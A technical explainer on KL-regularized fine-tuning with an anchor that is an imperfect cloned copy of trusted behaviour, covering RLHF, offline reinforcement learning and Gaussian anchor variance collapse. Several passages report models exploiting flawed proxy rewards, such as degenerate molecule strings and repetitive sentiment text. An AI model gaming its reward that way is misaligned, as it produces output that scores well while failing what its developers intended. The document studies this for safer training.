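# KL-regularized fine-tuning when the anchor policy is an imperfect copy

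## Why fine-tuning is anchored, and why the anchor is usually a copy

KL-regularized fine-tuning improves a trained decision-making system while keeping it close to behaviour that people already accept. Training maximizes the system's reward minus a penalty that grows with its distance from a second, fixed system, the anchor. Developers of language models use the method to turn text predictors into assistants. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning use the same penalty when learning from old records in fields such as robotics and health care, where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. The anchor is often a model trained to imitate the accepted behaviour from a limited sample, and the imitation has errors.

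### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation, or state. A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far, and whose action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) instead treats a complete response as a single action.

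A reward is a number that scores an action or its outcome. Training optimizes a proxy reward, which may come from a neural network fitted to human judgements or from a program that checks answers. The true reward measures the outcome the designers want, which they can rarely write down.

The distance in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies p and q in the same state,

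KL(p||q) = Σ p(a)·log(p(a)/q(a)),

where the sum runs over the actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. Suppose policy A goes left or right with equal probability, and policy B goes left 99% of the time. Then

KL(A||B) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats,

KL(B||A) = 0.99·ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

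If B never goes right, the first number becomes infinite, while the second rises only to ln 2, about 0.69. In fine-tuning, the KL penalty takes the tuned policy as its first argument and the anchor as its second. The penalty is therefore large when the tuned policy uses actions that the anchor almost never takes, and fairly small when it abandons actions that the anchor often takes.

### The objective and its solution

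For a single state, the objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r] − λ·KL(π||anchor),

where E_π[r] is the average reward under π and λ is the regularization strength. Notation varies a good deal. Many papers write β for λ, and others α, τ or η. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, an early use of the method that gave it the name "conservative fine-tuning", divide the reward by a constant c instead, which has the same effect as setting λ = c.

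The problem has an exact solution:

π*(a) = anchor(a)·exp(r(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(a) = λ·log(π*(a)/anchor(a)) + λ·log Z. Put this into the objective and the anchor terms cancel. What remains is

λ·log Z − λ·KL(π||π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Zhao (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

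The solution is the anchor reweighted by reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the anchor as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and the tuned policy as the posterior. For example, suppose the anchor takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively. At λ = 10, the tuned policy takes action 2 about 10.9% of the time, barely more than the anchor does. This rises to 23.2% at λ = 1, 85.8% at λ = 0.25 and 99.96% at λ = 0.1.

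As λ goes to infinity, the tuned policy approaches the anchor. As λ goes to zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward actions among those to which the anchor gives nonzero probability. For any positive λ, an action with zero probability under the anchor keeps zero probability under the tuned policy, whatever its reward. Neural language models rarely give exact zeros, though Zhao points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. If λ is exactly zero, the anchor drops out of the objective and no longer excludes any actions.

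When decisions come in sequence, an action affects later rewards as well as the immediate reward r. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) therefore gives the corresponding solution with r replaced by the advantage, which is the total future reward expected after an action minus the average expected from that state. The divergence also accumulates over an episode, so a gap of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 200-token response.

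### Two reasons for an anchor

The older reason comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states and cannot try new actions. Most algorithms estimate a value function, which is the total reward expected after taking a given action in a given state. They use bootstrapping, which means they add the recorded reward for one step to the current estimate for whatever the new policy would do next. If the dataset has no examples of that next action in that state, no data directly supports the network's estimate for it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

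Errors in the value estimates do not average out, because policy improvement favours the actions with the highest estimated value and so tends to select ones the network has overestimated. These overestimates then inflate the estimates for earlier states. An online learner could try the action, observe a lower return than predicted and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) cites two earlier studies in which a standard algorithm, DDPG, failed to learn a good policy offline even when a single behaviour policy had collected all the data. A penalty for departing from the behaviour in the dataset keeps the learner to actions whose value estimates have some support in the data.

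Fine-tuning language models on learned rewards presents the same difficulty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward model, r, to human choices among texts sampled from the original model. These data supported r's scores only for text of that kind, and one stated purpose of the KL penalty was to keep the policy near "the range where r is valid".

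The other reason is that optimization exploits a flawed proxy. More data near the anchor may not help, because the proxy can be wrong about familiar behaviour too. Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write molecules as strings of characters, with rewards for validity and drug-like properties. It scored well by producing the one-atom string "N" over and over, or long chains of carbon. This happened while they were developing a method that already had an anchor, and they had to fix the reward as well. In their melody experiment, they also trained a version on music-theory rules alone, with no anchor. The original model gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give.

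Ziegler and colleagues show the same thing in text. Without a penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". A bug in the same project shows that an anchor can preserve fluency without correcting the goal. A code change reversed the sign of the reward but left the model regularized towards natural language, so the model learned to write fluent text of the kind that human raters had been told to mark down.

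Korbak and colleagues add an argument that would hold even for a perfect reward. Maximizing reward alone puts all probability on the best output, or on a few tied ones, but users usually want varied text. This is a good reason to want some spread in the outputs, but it does not by itself settle which anchor to use. Some developers drop the penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several 2025 works that report better performance with λ = 0.

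### Where anchors come from

In offline reinforcement learning, the natural anchor is the behaviour policy, meaning whatever produced the data. That might be a group of doctors, a hand-written controller or a mixture of older systems. The learner does not have this policy, only its recorded actions. The penalty needs the probability of every action that the tuned policy might take, and in a large or continuous state space the dataset often holds just one action for a given state. So researchers fit a substitute by behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on the recorded pairs. Wu and colleagues write it as

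copy = the policy π̂ that maximizes the average of log π̂(a|s) over the dataset,

and they call the result the "cloned policy" to keep it apart from the true one. Where states repeat often enough, simple counts can do the same job. Prudencio and colleagues regard this dependence on an estimate as one of the main limitations of such methods, which can "fail dramatically" when the estimate is wrong.

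With unlimited data, behaviour cloning minimizes KL(trusted||copy), which is an average over the trusted policy's actions. The later fine-tuning penalty uses KL(tuned||copy), which is an average over the tuned policy's actions. Fine-tuning therefore relies on the copy's probabilities for actions that can include ones for which cloning had little or no evidence. The copy can end up assigning too little probability to actions the trusted policy takes and too much to actions it avoids.

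Developers usually fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first pretrain a model to predict a large body of text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are examples of good responses, often written by people. This supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning, with the human demonstrators as the behaviour policy. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) describes the remaining steps. The fine-tuned model generates pairs of responses, human labellers choose between them, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the reward model's score under a KL penalty. The anchor for this penalty is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which is also where the tuned policy starts.

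Ziegler and colleagues used an earlier version of this recipe, without demonstrations of the task. Their anchor for story continuations was a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had trained further on books. During fine-tuning, they adjusted λ to reach a target divergence of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment, over continuations of about 24 tokens. At 10 nats, the tuned model's outputs were, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as likely under the tuned model as under the anchor.

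A third source is distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to match the output distribution of a larger teacher. If developers then fine-tune the student with a reward and use the student from before fine-tuning as the anchor, the penalty measures distance from the student's approximation of the teacher, not from the teacher itself.

### Three policies, and access to each

All three settings involve a trusted policy, whose behaviour we want to stay close to; an anchor policy, from which the penalty measures distance; and a tuned policy, which the optimization produces. The trusted policy need not be excellent. Wu and colleagues deliberately collected their data with half-trained policies plus random noise, and they had reason to stay near such a policy because the data show what its actions lead to. The settings differ mainly in what information a developer can get from the trusted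 policy.

| Setting | Trusted policy | Anchor policy | Tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline reinforcement learning | Source of the data: recorded actions only, no new samples or probabilities | Clone of the recorded behaviour: samples and probabilities in any state | Samples and probabilities in any state, but no trials in the environment during training |
| RLHF | Human demonstrators: more samples at a cost, no probabilities | Supervised fine-tuned model: samples and probabilities for any prompt | Samples and probabilities for any prompt, with scores from the reward model |
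| Fine-tuning after distillation | Teacher model: samples for any prompt, probabilities if the developer has that access | Student before fine-tuning: samples and probabilities for any prompt | Samples and probabilities for any prompt |

Some work assumes that the anchor is itself the trusted policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for instance, starts from a "known (reliable)" reference policy. This is reasonable when people want to preserve something about the anchor itself, such as the fluency of a particular pretrained model. When they care about the demonstrators or teacher it copies, the copy's errors affect the closed-form solution, because each action's weight is proportional to its probability under the anchor. If the copy gives an action a tenth of the probability that the trusted policy gives it, the action's weight before normalization is a tenth of what it should be, and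 the action needs an extra reward of λ·ln 10, about 2.3λ, to make up the difference.

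## Missing and excess probability in a copied policy

An action that the copy underweights needs more reward to reach a given probability during fine-tuning, and one that it overweights needs less. Ordinary cloning limits underweighting where there is enough data, but it barely corrects small amounts of overweighting. Fine-tuning can then turn a small overweighted probability into a large one.

### The two errors, and a separate problem

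For an action a in a state s, the copy's error is the log ratio log(copy(a|s)/trusted(a|s)). It is negative when the copy gives the action too little probability and positive when it gives too much. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) uses the same measure for whole sentences.

Both policies' probabilities sum to one, so whatever the copy takes from some actions it gives to others. Where the probability goes matters more than how much of it moves. If the copy raises an action from 0.5 to 0.6, the log ratio there is only 0.18. If it gives the same 0.1 to an action that the trusted policy never takes, the log ratio is infinite. The two errors therefore need definitions based on ratios. For a chosen factor N,

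missing probability = the chance that an action drawn from the trusted policy has trusted/copy ≥ N,

excess probability = the chance that an action drawn from the copy has copy/trusted ≥ N.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls missing probability the coverage profile and applies it to complete responses. Excess probability is the same quantity with the two policies swapped. When N is large, missing probability comes from actions that the copy has almost lost, and excess probability comes from actions that the trusted policy would almost never take.

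Missing and excess probability are errors in the copy, separate from the quality of the policy being copied. Zang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the new policy's return is at least the behaviour policy's return plus the estimated improvement, minus both an error in estimating that improvement and a cloning error. More demonstrations can reduce the cloning error, but even a perfect clone does not raise the behaviour policy's own return. When the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random, their method failed to improve on it, although a uniform policy is easy to copy.

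### What maximum-likelihood cloning penalizes

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, show why behaviour cloning reduces KL(trusted||copy). The cloning loss equals this divergence, averaged over the states the trusted policy visits, plus the trusted policy's entropy, which does not depend on the copy.

This divergence weights each action's term by the trusted policy's probability of taking that action. It is therefore infinite if the copy gives zero probability to an action the trusted policy sometimes takes, while an action the trusted policy never takes contributes nothing. Excess probability raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving less for the other actions. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, describe this as "no explicit penalty for generating outlier samples".

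A small calculation shows the difference in scale. Suppose the trusted policy takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1. A copy that gives action 2 only 0.001, and action 1 the rest, has a divergence of

0.9·ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.001) ≈ 0.37 nats.

Another copy keeps actions 1 and 2 in the right proportion but gives probability 0.001 to a third action, which the trusted policy never takes. Its divergence is −ln(0.999), about 0.001 nats, roughly 370 times smaller than the previous copy's. Even 1,000 demonstrations would be only about 2.7 times as likely under a perfect copy as under this one, so they provide little evidence against it.

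A low cloning divergence partly limits both missing and excess probability. Chen and colleagues prove that missing probability at factor N is at most KL(trusted||copy)/(ln N − 1). With a divergence of 0.1 nats, the copy can underweight at most 2.8% of the trusted policy's choices by a factor of 100 or more. At the same divergence, the copy can put at most 1 − exp(−KL), or 9.5%, of its total probability on actions that the trusted policy never takes, but the ratio copy/trusted is still infinite for every such action that the copy might take.

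Even for missing probability, the loss is a rough guide. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that coverage sometimes got worse while the KL divergence kept falling. For large N, coverage predicted better than KL divergence whether at least one of N sampled answers would be correct.

The fine-tuning penalty takes the KL divergence in the other direction. According to *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026), the student must cover everything the teacher does when the teacher comes first in the divergence, and the roles swap when the student comes first.

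Cloning in the second direction would penalize excess probability heavily, but it requires the trusted policy's probability for each action the copy might take, which demonstrations do not provide. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, therefore use KL(expert||learner), which they can evaluate from recorded actions. They treat the expert as deterministic, so its entropy is zero. Chen and colleagues point out that in general even this divergence cannot be estimated, because the entropy of the data source is unknown. Developers can measure only the cross-entropy loss, which is an upper bound on the divergence, unless the source is a teacher model that reveals its probabilities.

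### The gap between the two divergences

For any action, log(tuned/trusted) equals log(tuned/copy) plus log(copy/trusted). Averaging over the tuned policy's actions gives

KL(tuned||trusted) = KL(tuned||copy) + E_tuned[log(copy/trusted)].

*On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) gives the same identity for continuous distributions. The left-hand side is the true distance from the trusted policy, the first term on the right is the fine-tuning penalty, and the remaining term is the difference between them. That term is positive when the tuned policy concentrates on actions with excess probability in the copy, so the penalty understates the true distance. It is negative when the tuned policy favours actions that the copy underweights, so the penalty is stricter than intended. In the two-action example above, even a tuned policy identical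 to the trusted one would have a divergence of 0.37 nats from the copy.

Developers usually judge a copy by its loss on held-out demonstrations. Apart from the entropy constant, that loss is an average of the same log ratio, with its sign reversed, over the trusted policy's actions, while the gap is an average over the tuned policy's actions. Fine-tuning moves probability towards high-reward actions, whether or not the demonstrations contain them, so a good held-out loss does not imply a small gap. The gap over an episode also depends on which states are visited. Liu and colleagues sum the divergence over the states reached by the first policy in it, and for the gap that policy is the tuned one.

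A limit on the ratio would also limit the gap. If copy(a|s) ≤ c·trusted(a|s) for every action in every state, then log(copy/trusted) never exceeds log c in a single decision, and neither does its average. So, for one decision,

KL(tuned||trusted) ≤ KL(tuned||copy) + log c.

With c = 2, the gap is at most 0.69 nats, whatever the reward. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses c = 1, which makes a KL budget against the copy at least as strict as the same budget against the trusted policy. Two different policies cannot satisfy this condition if each policy's probabilities sum to one. In the paper, the copy's probabilities can sum to less than one, and the copy asks for help with the remaining probability.

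This bound is hard to use in practice. Calculating c requires the trusted policy's probabilities, and no finite c exists if the copy gives any probability to an action that the trusted policy never takes. Neural language models usually do give such actions some probability. The bound also weakens as responses get longer. Liu and colleagues note that a limit of e^G on the ratio at each step allows a ratio of e^(HG) over H steps. With c = 1.05 per token, the gap over a 200-token response could reach 9.8 nats, nearly as much as the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their positive-sentiment model in total.

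### Why two small divergences are not enough

With an ordinary distance, if the trusted and tuned policies are both close to the copy, they must be fairly close to each other. This is the triangle inequality, and KL divergence does not obey it. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions. Let Bernoulli(p) be the policy that takes action 1 with probability p and action 0 otherwise. For any ε between 0 and 1, set trusted = Bernoulli(0) and copy = tuned = Bernoulli(ε/2). Then

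KL(tuned||copy) = 0,

KL(trusted||copy) = −ln(1 − ε/2) ≤ ε,

KL(tuned||trusted) = ∞.

The last divergence is infinite because the tuned policy sometimes takes action 1 and the trusted policy never does. Making ε smaller does not make the divergence finite.

The infinity alone does not indicate a serious problem. With ε = 0.002, the tuned policy takes action 1 once in a thousand decisions, exactly as often as the copy, and fine-tuning has changed nothing. Taking the action that often may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the action is. The larger concern is that a reward can make the action common.

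The proof also relies on the policies being free to take any form. For Gaussian distributions, a relaxed triangle inequality holds. If KL(P||Q) ≤ ε₁ and KL(Q||R) ≤ ε₂, then KL(P||R) is less than 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), plus terms that become negligible when both are small. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the exact maximum. With both divergences at 0.01 nats, the limit is about 0.08. Many robot-control policies are Gaussian in each state, but the result helps only if the trusted policy is Gaussian too, which rules out a human driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right.

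For other distributions, a similar inequality holds if a stricter measure replaces one of the two divergences. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017) proves a weak triangle inequality of this kind for Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL. The log c bound also uses a stricter measure, the largest log ratio between the copy and the trusted policy instead of an average.

### An action that the trusted policy never takes

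Suppose the copy gives probability 0.001 to an action that the trusted policy never takes, and the proxy reward for that action is 10 higher than for all the others. At λ = 1, the closed-form solution gives it a probability of

0.001·e¹⁰ / (0.001·e¹⁰ + 0.999) ≈ 0.957.

The tuned policy now takes the action about 96% of the time. Its divergence from the copy is

0.957·ln(0.957/0.001) + 0.043·ln(0.043/0.999) ≈ 6.4 nats,

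while its divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. The penalty has worked as designed: the average proxy reward rises by about 9.6, which more than pays for a penalty of 6.4. If the copy is otherwise accurate, its divergence on the trusted policy's actions is only 0.001 nats, and no held-out demonstration contains the action. A larger λ would reduce the problem, bringing the action down to 13% at λ = 2, but it would also hold back useful changes.

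In the next table, the copy's probability stays at 0.001 while the trusted policy's probability varies. The last two columns describe the policy tuned against the copy, and that policy is the same in every row.

| Trusted policy takes the action | Share after tuning against the trusted policy | Share after tuning against the copy | KL from the trusted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 96% | Infinite |
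| Once in a million decisions | 2.2% | 96% | 13.0 nats |
| Once in a thousand decisions | 96% | 96% | 6.4 nats |

The problem does not depend on an exact zero. In the middle row, the copy overestimates the probability of a very rare action by a factor of a thousand, which raises the tuned policy's probability of taking it from 2.2% to 96%. In the bottom row, the copy is accurate, but the tuned policy still takes the action 96% of the time, because a high enough reward can cause large changes even with a perfect anchor. Not every unwelcome result of fine-tuning therefore comes from an error in the copy.

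Missing probability has the opposite effect. Suppose the trusted policy takes a useful action 10% of the time, the copy takes it 0.1% of the time, and the action's reward is 3 higher than that of the others. At λ = 1, tuning against the trusted policy would raise the action's probability to 69%, but tuning against the copy raises it only to 2%. The result is usually a lost improvement, but it can be more serious if the missing action is a precaution, such as stopping to ask for help.

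### Where the errors come from

A copy trained on finite data can miss rare actions. If the trusted policy takes an action once in a thousand decisions, a dataset of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of not containing it. A copy based on simple counts would then give that action zero probability, and KL(trusted||copy) would be infinite. Chen and colleagues use a similar example to explain why the divergence can be huge even when the copy covers nearly everything the trusted policy does.

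Neural networks generalize beyond the examples they see, but they still make both kinds of error. To measure these errors, LeBrun and colleagues trained a GPT-2-medium model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used it as a trusted source with known probabilities. They then trained other models on a million sentences sampled from the source, and compared these copies' probabilities with the source's on 500,000 new ones. The copies gave the new sentences too little probability. Some average shortfall was inevitable, because the mean log ratio on the source's own sentences equals −KL(trusted||copy), which cannot be positive. More informatively, the shortfall grew as the sentences became rarer.

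To see where the lost probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and substituting tokens, up to 30 times each. The copy gave too much probability to the badly damaged sentences, which the source would hardly ever produce. The copy had trained on 30 million sentences, by which point more data helped little, and it had the same architecture as the source, so a limited model class is an unlikely explanation. The models are small by today's standards, and text sampled from GPT-2 may have less structure than human writing, but the experiment measures both the missing and the excess probability directly.

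Sometimes no model in the available class can represent the trusted policy. Ke and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who steers left around an obstacle on some laps and right on others. If the copy is a Gaussian with fixed variance, it has only one peak. Maximum likelihood puts that peak between the two directions, however many laps are in the data, so the copy drives into the obstacle.

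Cloning trains the copy only on states that the trusted policy visits. Fine-tuning can lead to other states, where the copy's probabilities are extrapolations that held-out demonstrations do not test. The copy may be overconfident there, with a variance close to zero. It may also allow behaviour that the demonstrator would never show, which Cohen and colleagues prove can happen with an idealized Bayesian imitator. In simulated robot tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that newer imitation methods outperformed cloning mostly because they matched the expert's states as well as its actions.

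**Errors that compound.** A small mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the next mistake is larger. This does not always happen. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses cloning with the log loss when the model class contains the trusted policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the copy's episodes and the trusted policy's is at most

2·log(|Π|/δ)/n,

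where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of recorded episodes. The length of an episode does not appear in the formula.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that this can fail when the class does not contain the trusted policy. In their example, some model in the class is within squared distance ε² of the trusted policy, but cloning selects one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the sequence length, until it reaches a constant.

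Hellinger distance, unlike KL, is always finite, so it can be small even when some log ratios are infinite. In the example with the forbidden action, the squared distance between the copy and the trusted policy is only about 0.001. A small bound on this distance shows that the copy behaves much like the trusted policy, but not that a policy tuned against the copy will.

Training noise can cause compounding too. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, cloned a deterministic expert that controlled a simulated two-legged walker. They used 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and a network able to represent the expert, which largely ruled out a shortage of data or a limited model class as the cause of any failure. The loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the reward over a full episode swung sharply, even between consecutive training updates. The swings continued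 when they supplied fresh data at every update. They traced the swings to noise in the updates, which the walker's dynamics amplified, and found that averaging the network's weights over many updates greatly reduced them. The Hellinger bound does not rule this out, because it applies to the policy that exactly minimizes the log loss, not to every policy reached during training.

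## When the copy is overconfident away from its data

When a copied robot policy is Gaussian in each state, a smaller standard deviation increases the KL penalty for moving away from the mean. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that neural-network copies trained by maximum likelihood have almost no variance in states far from the demonstrations, where their mean actions are least reliable. A narrow distribution around a wrong mean puts too much probability on actions near that mean and too little almost everywhere else. The penalty then keeps the fine-tuned policy close to poor actions in the states where it most needs to change.

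### How the variance collapses

For a recorded action a, a Gaussian copy with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ has the loss

ln σ₀ + (a − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) + constant.

The loss is lowest when σ₀ equals the typical size of the copy's prediction errors, so near the demonstrations σ₀ reflects how much the expert's actions vary. Elsewhere, σ₀ is whatever the network extrapolates.

Rudner and colleagues found that the copy's variance shrinks away from its data, when it should grow. They cloned 25 demonstrations of a simulated five-fingered hand opening a door, and plotted the copy's variance over a two-dimensional projection of the 39-dimensional state. The variance was small along the demonstrations and nearly zero away from them. Across five training runs, the variance away from the demonstrations kept falling as training continued. They suggest that the network uses its limited capacity to fit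 the demonstrated actions. That would explain why nothing keeps the variance up elsewhere, but not why it falls rather than rises.

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) describes a related failure. Many policies pass the Gaussian through a tanh function to keep actions within an allowed range. Far from the data, the network's raw output can become large, and the tanh concentrates nearly all the probability near one end of the range.

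### Why a narrow anchor overwhelms the reward

If the tuned policy is Gaussian too, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the copy for a single action dimension is

KL(tuned||copy) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two means are 0.3 apart. The divergence for a single decision is 4.5 nats if the copy's standard deviation is also 0.1, and about 497 nats if it is 0.01. The next table gives the values in between, along with the slope of the penalty at an action 0.3 from the copy's mean.

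| Copy's variance | Copy's standard deviation | KL, means 0.3 apart | KL, means equal | Slope of the penalty at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.5 nats | 0 nats | 30 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 9.2 nats | 0.15 nats | 60 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 48 nats | 3.3 nats | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 497 nats | 47 nats | 3,000 |

The KL penalty can be large even when the two policies' means agree, because the tuned policy's actions are more spread out than the copy's. The penalty then pushes the tuned policy to narrow its distribution and stop exploring.

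The slope in the last column is what destabilizes training. In the actor–critic methods that Rudner and colleagues study, each update moves the tuned policy's actions in the direction that raises their estimated value, and the KL penalty adds a term of size

λ·(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

pointing back towards the copy's mean. They prove that, for a fixed distance from that mean, the gradient of the policy's loss grows as 1/σ₀², without limit as σ₀ approaches zero. The penalties also count towards the return, so they enter the value estimates for earlier states, and the gradients used to train the value function grew in the same way.

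Clipping the gradients would avoid numerical overflow but would not remove the underlying problem, because the best policy under the penalty is itself too close to the copy. Suppose the reward rises steadily with the action, with slope g. The closed-form solution is then a Gaussian with the copy's standard deviation and a mean of

μ₀ + g·σ₀²/λ.

At λ = 1, moving the mean by 0.3 requires a slope of 30 when σ₀ is 0.1 and 3,000 when σ₀ is 0.01. Dividing σ₀ by 10 therefore affects the mean in that state the same way as multiplying λ by 100.

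### Experiments on variance and performance

Rudner and colleagues first tested the effect of the variance's size alone, on simulated walking and running robots. They gave the anchor a fixed mean that achieved 60% of optimal performance, set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state, and fine-tuned a policy against it in the simulator. As the variance shrank, the KL penalty and the gradients grew sharply, training became unstable, and returns either collapsed or improved less. Still smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow. Because the variance was the same in every state, this experiment shows that a narrow anchor is harmful, but not that the harm comes from states away from the data.

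The door-opening task provides a closer test, with a binary reward for whether the hand opens the door. All the anchors had the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time on its own, and only their variance functions differed. With variances from standard neural-network methods, including ensembles, the tuned policy succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, it reached nearly 100%. The mean cannot explain this gap, and fine-tuning with the neural-network variances left the policy far worse than the anchor's own mean. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the variance's shape from that of its overall size, because the Gaussian process also gave much larger variances. Running the same mean with a large constant variance would help separate the two.

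The trouble with neural-network anchors is worst when demonstrations are scarce. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Rudner and colleagues built anchors from either 15 demonstrations or one, each containing 1,000 recorded decisions. They compared the Gaussian process with an ensemble of networks and with a network that estimates its uncertainty by randomly dropping units. With 15 demonstrations, all three did well, though the Gaussian process led to the highest return. With one demonstration, the Gaussian process did just as well as before, and its advantage over the neural-network anchors widened.

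In the full comparison, on three locomotion tasks and two hand-manipulation tasks, the Gaussian-process anchor matched or beat every alternative. The method of Wu and colleagues, which used the same actor–critic algorithm but a neural-network copy as its anchor, learned more slowly on the locomotion tasks and ended with lower returns. On the door task, the Gaussian-process version reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, which uses no explicit copy, needed four times as many.

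All five tasks were simulated, and their states were lists of numbers, not camera images. The demonstrations came from experts that performed well or at least completed the task, and no dataset had more than 15,000 decisions. The derivation of the exploding gradient applies to any Gaussian anchor, but these experiments cannot show how often a copy trained on a large and varied dataset would become narrow enough for the exploding gradient to matter.

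### The Gaussian-process anchor

A Gaussian process predicts the action in a new state by comparing that state with every recorded one. The comparison uses a kernel, k, a function that is large for similar states and close to zero for dissimilar ones. Write S for the recorded states, A for the recorded actions, K for the matrix of kernel values between recorded states, and m for the mean action assumed before seeing any data. Then

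mean at s = m + k(s,S)·K⁻¹·(A − m),

variance at s = k(s,s) − k(s,S)·K⁻¹·k(S,s).

The second term of the variance is the reduction in uncertainty due to the data. Far from every recorded state, k(s,S) is close to zero, so the variance returns to its starting value k(s,s) and the mean returns to m.

With one recorded state, a starting variance of 1 and the common kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the anchor's variance is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), where d is the distance from the recorded state and ℓ is a chosen length scale. The variance is 0 at the recorded state, 0.22 at half a length scale away, 0.63 at one and 0.98 at two. A policy tuned against this anchor has to stay close to the expert in familiar states but can explore elsewhere with little KL penalty. Rudner and colleagues call their method N-PPAC, for Non-Parametric Prior Actor–Critic.

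The main drawback is computation time. The time to fit the process grows with the cube of the number of recorded decisions, although Rudner and colleagues cite work that has made exact fitting possible for more than a million points. The time to evaluate the anchor during fine-tuning grows with the square of that number. On HalfCheetah, a training epoch took 16 seconds with 1,000 recorded decisions, 18 with 5,000 and 47 with 15,000, compared with 12 for a single network. They describe the increase as modest, which is more accurate for small demonstration sets than for large ones.

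The kernel also needs a useful measure of similarity between states. Distances between lists of joint angles and positions are often meaningful, but two camera images can differ in nearly every pixel even when the same action is right for both.

### Why simpler repairs helped less

The obvious repair is to set a minimum variance. Rudner and colleagues had already used a floor of about 0.01 for every neural-network anchor in their experiments. In the table above, that value corresponds to a penalty of 4.5 nats rather than 497, so a floor prevents the most extreme penalties. But it leaves the anchor no wider in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, and the penalty still favours the copy's mean even where that mean is poor.

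Another approach, used by Wu and colleagues, is to add an entropy bonus to the cloning loss, which rewards the copy for spreading out its probability. The bonus reduced the collapse, but in the door-opening plots the variance still tended to be higher near the demonstrations than away from them, with isolated patches of high variance far from the data. Penalizing large network weights did not correct this pattern either, and a strong penalty made the copy fit the expert's variation badly.

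The variance of an ensemble's prediction is the average of the individual networks' variances plus the variance of their means. Both parts can be small if the networks extrapolate in the same way. In plots for ensembles of 2 to 10 networks, the variance collapsed in some regions away from the demonstrations but not in others.

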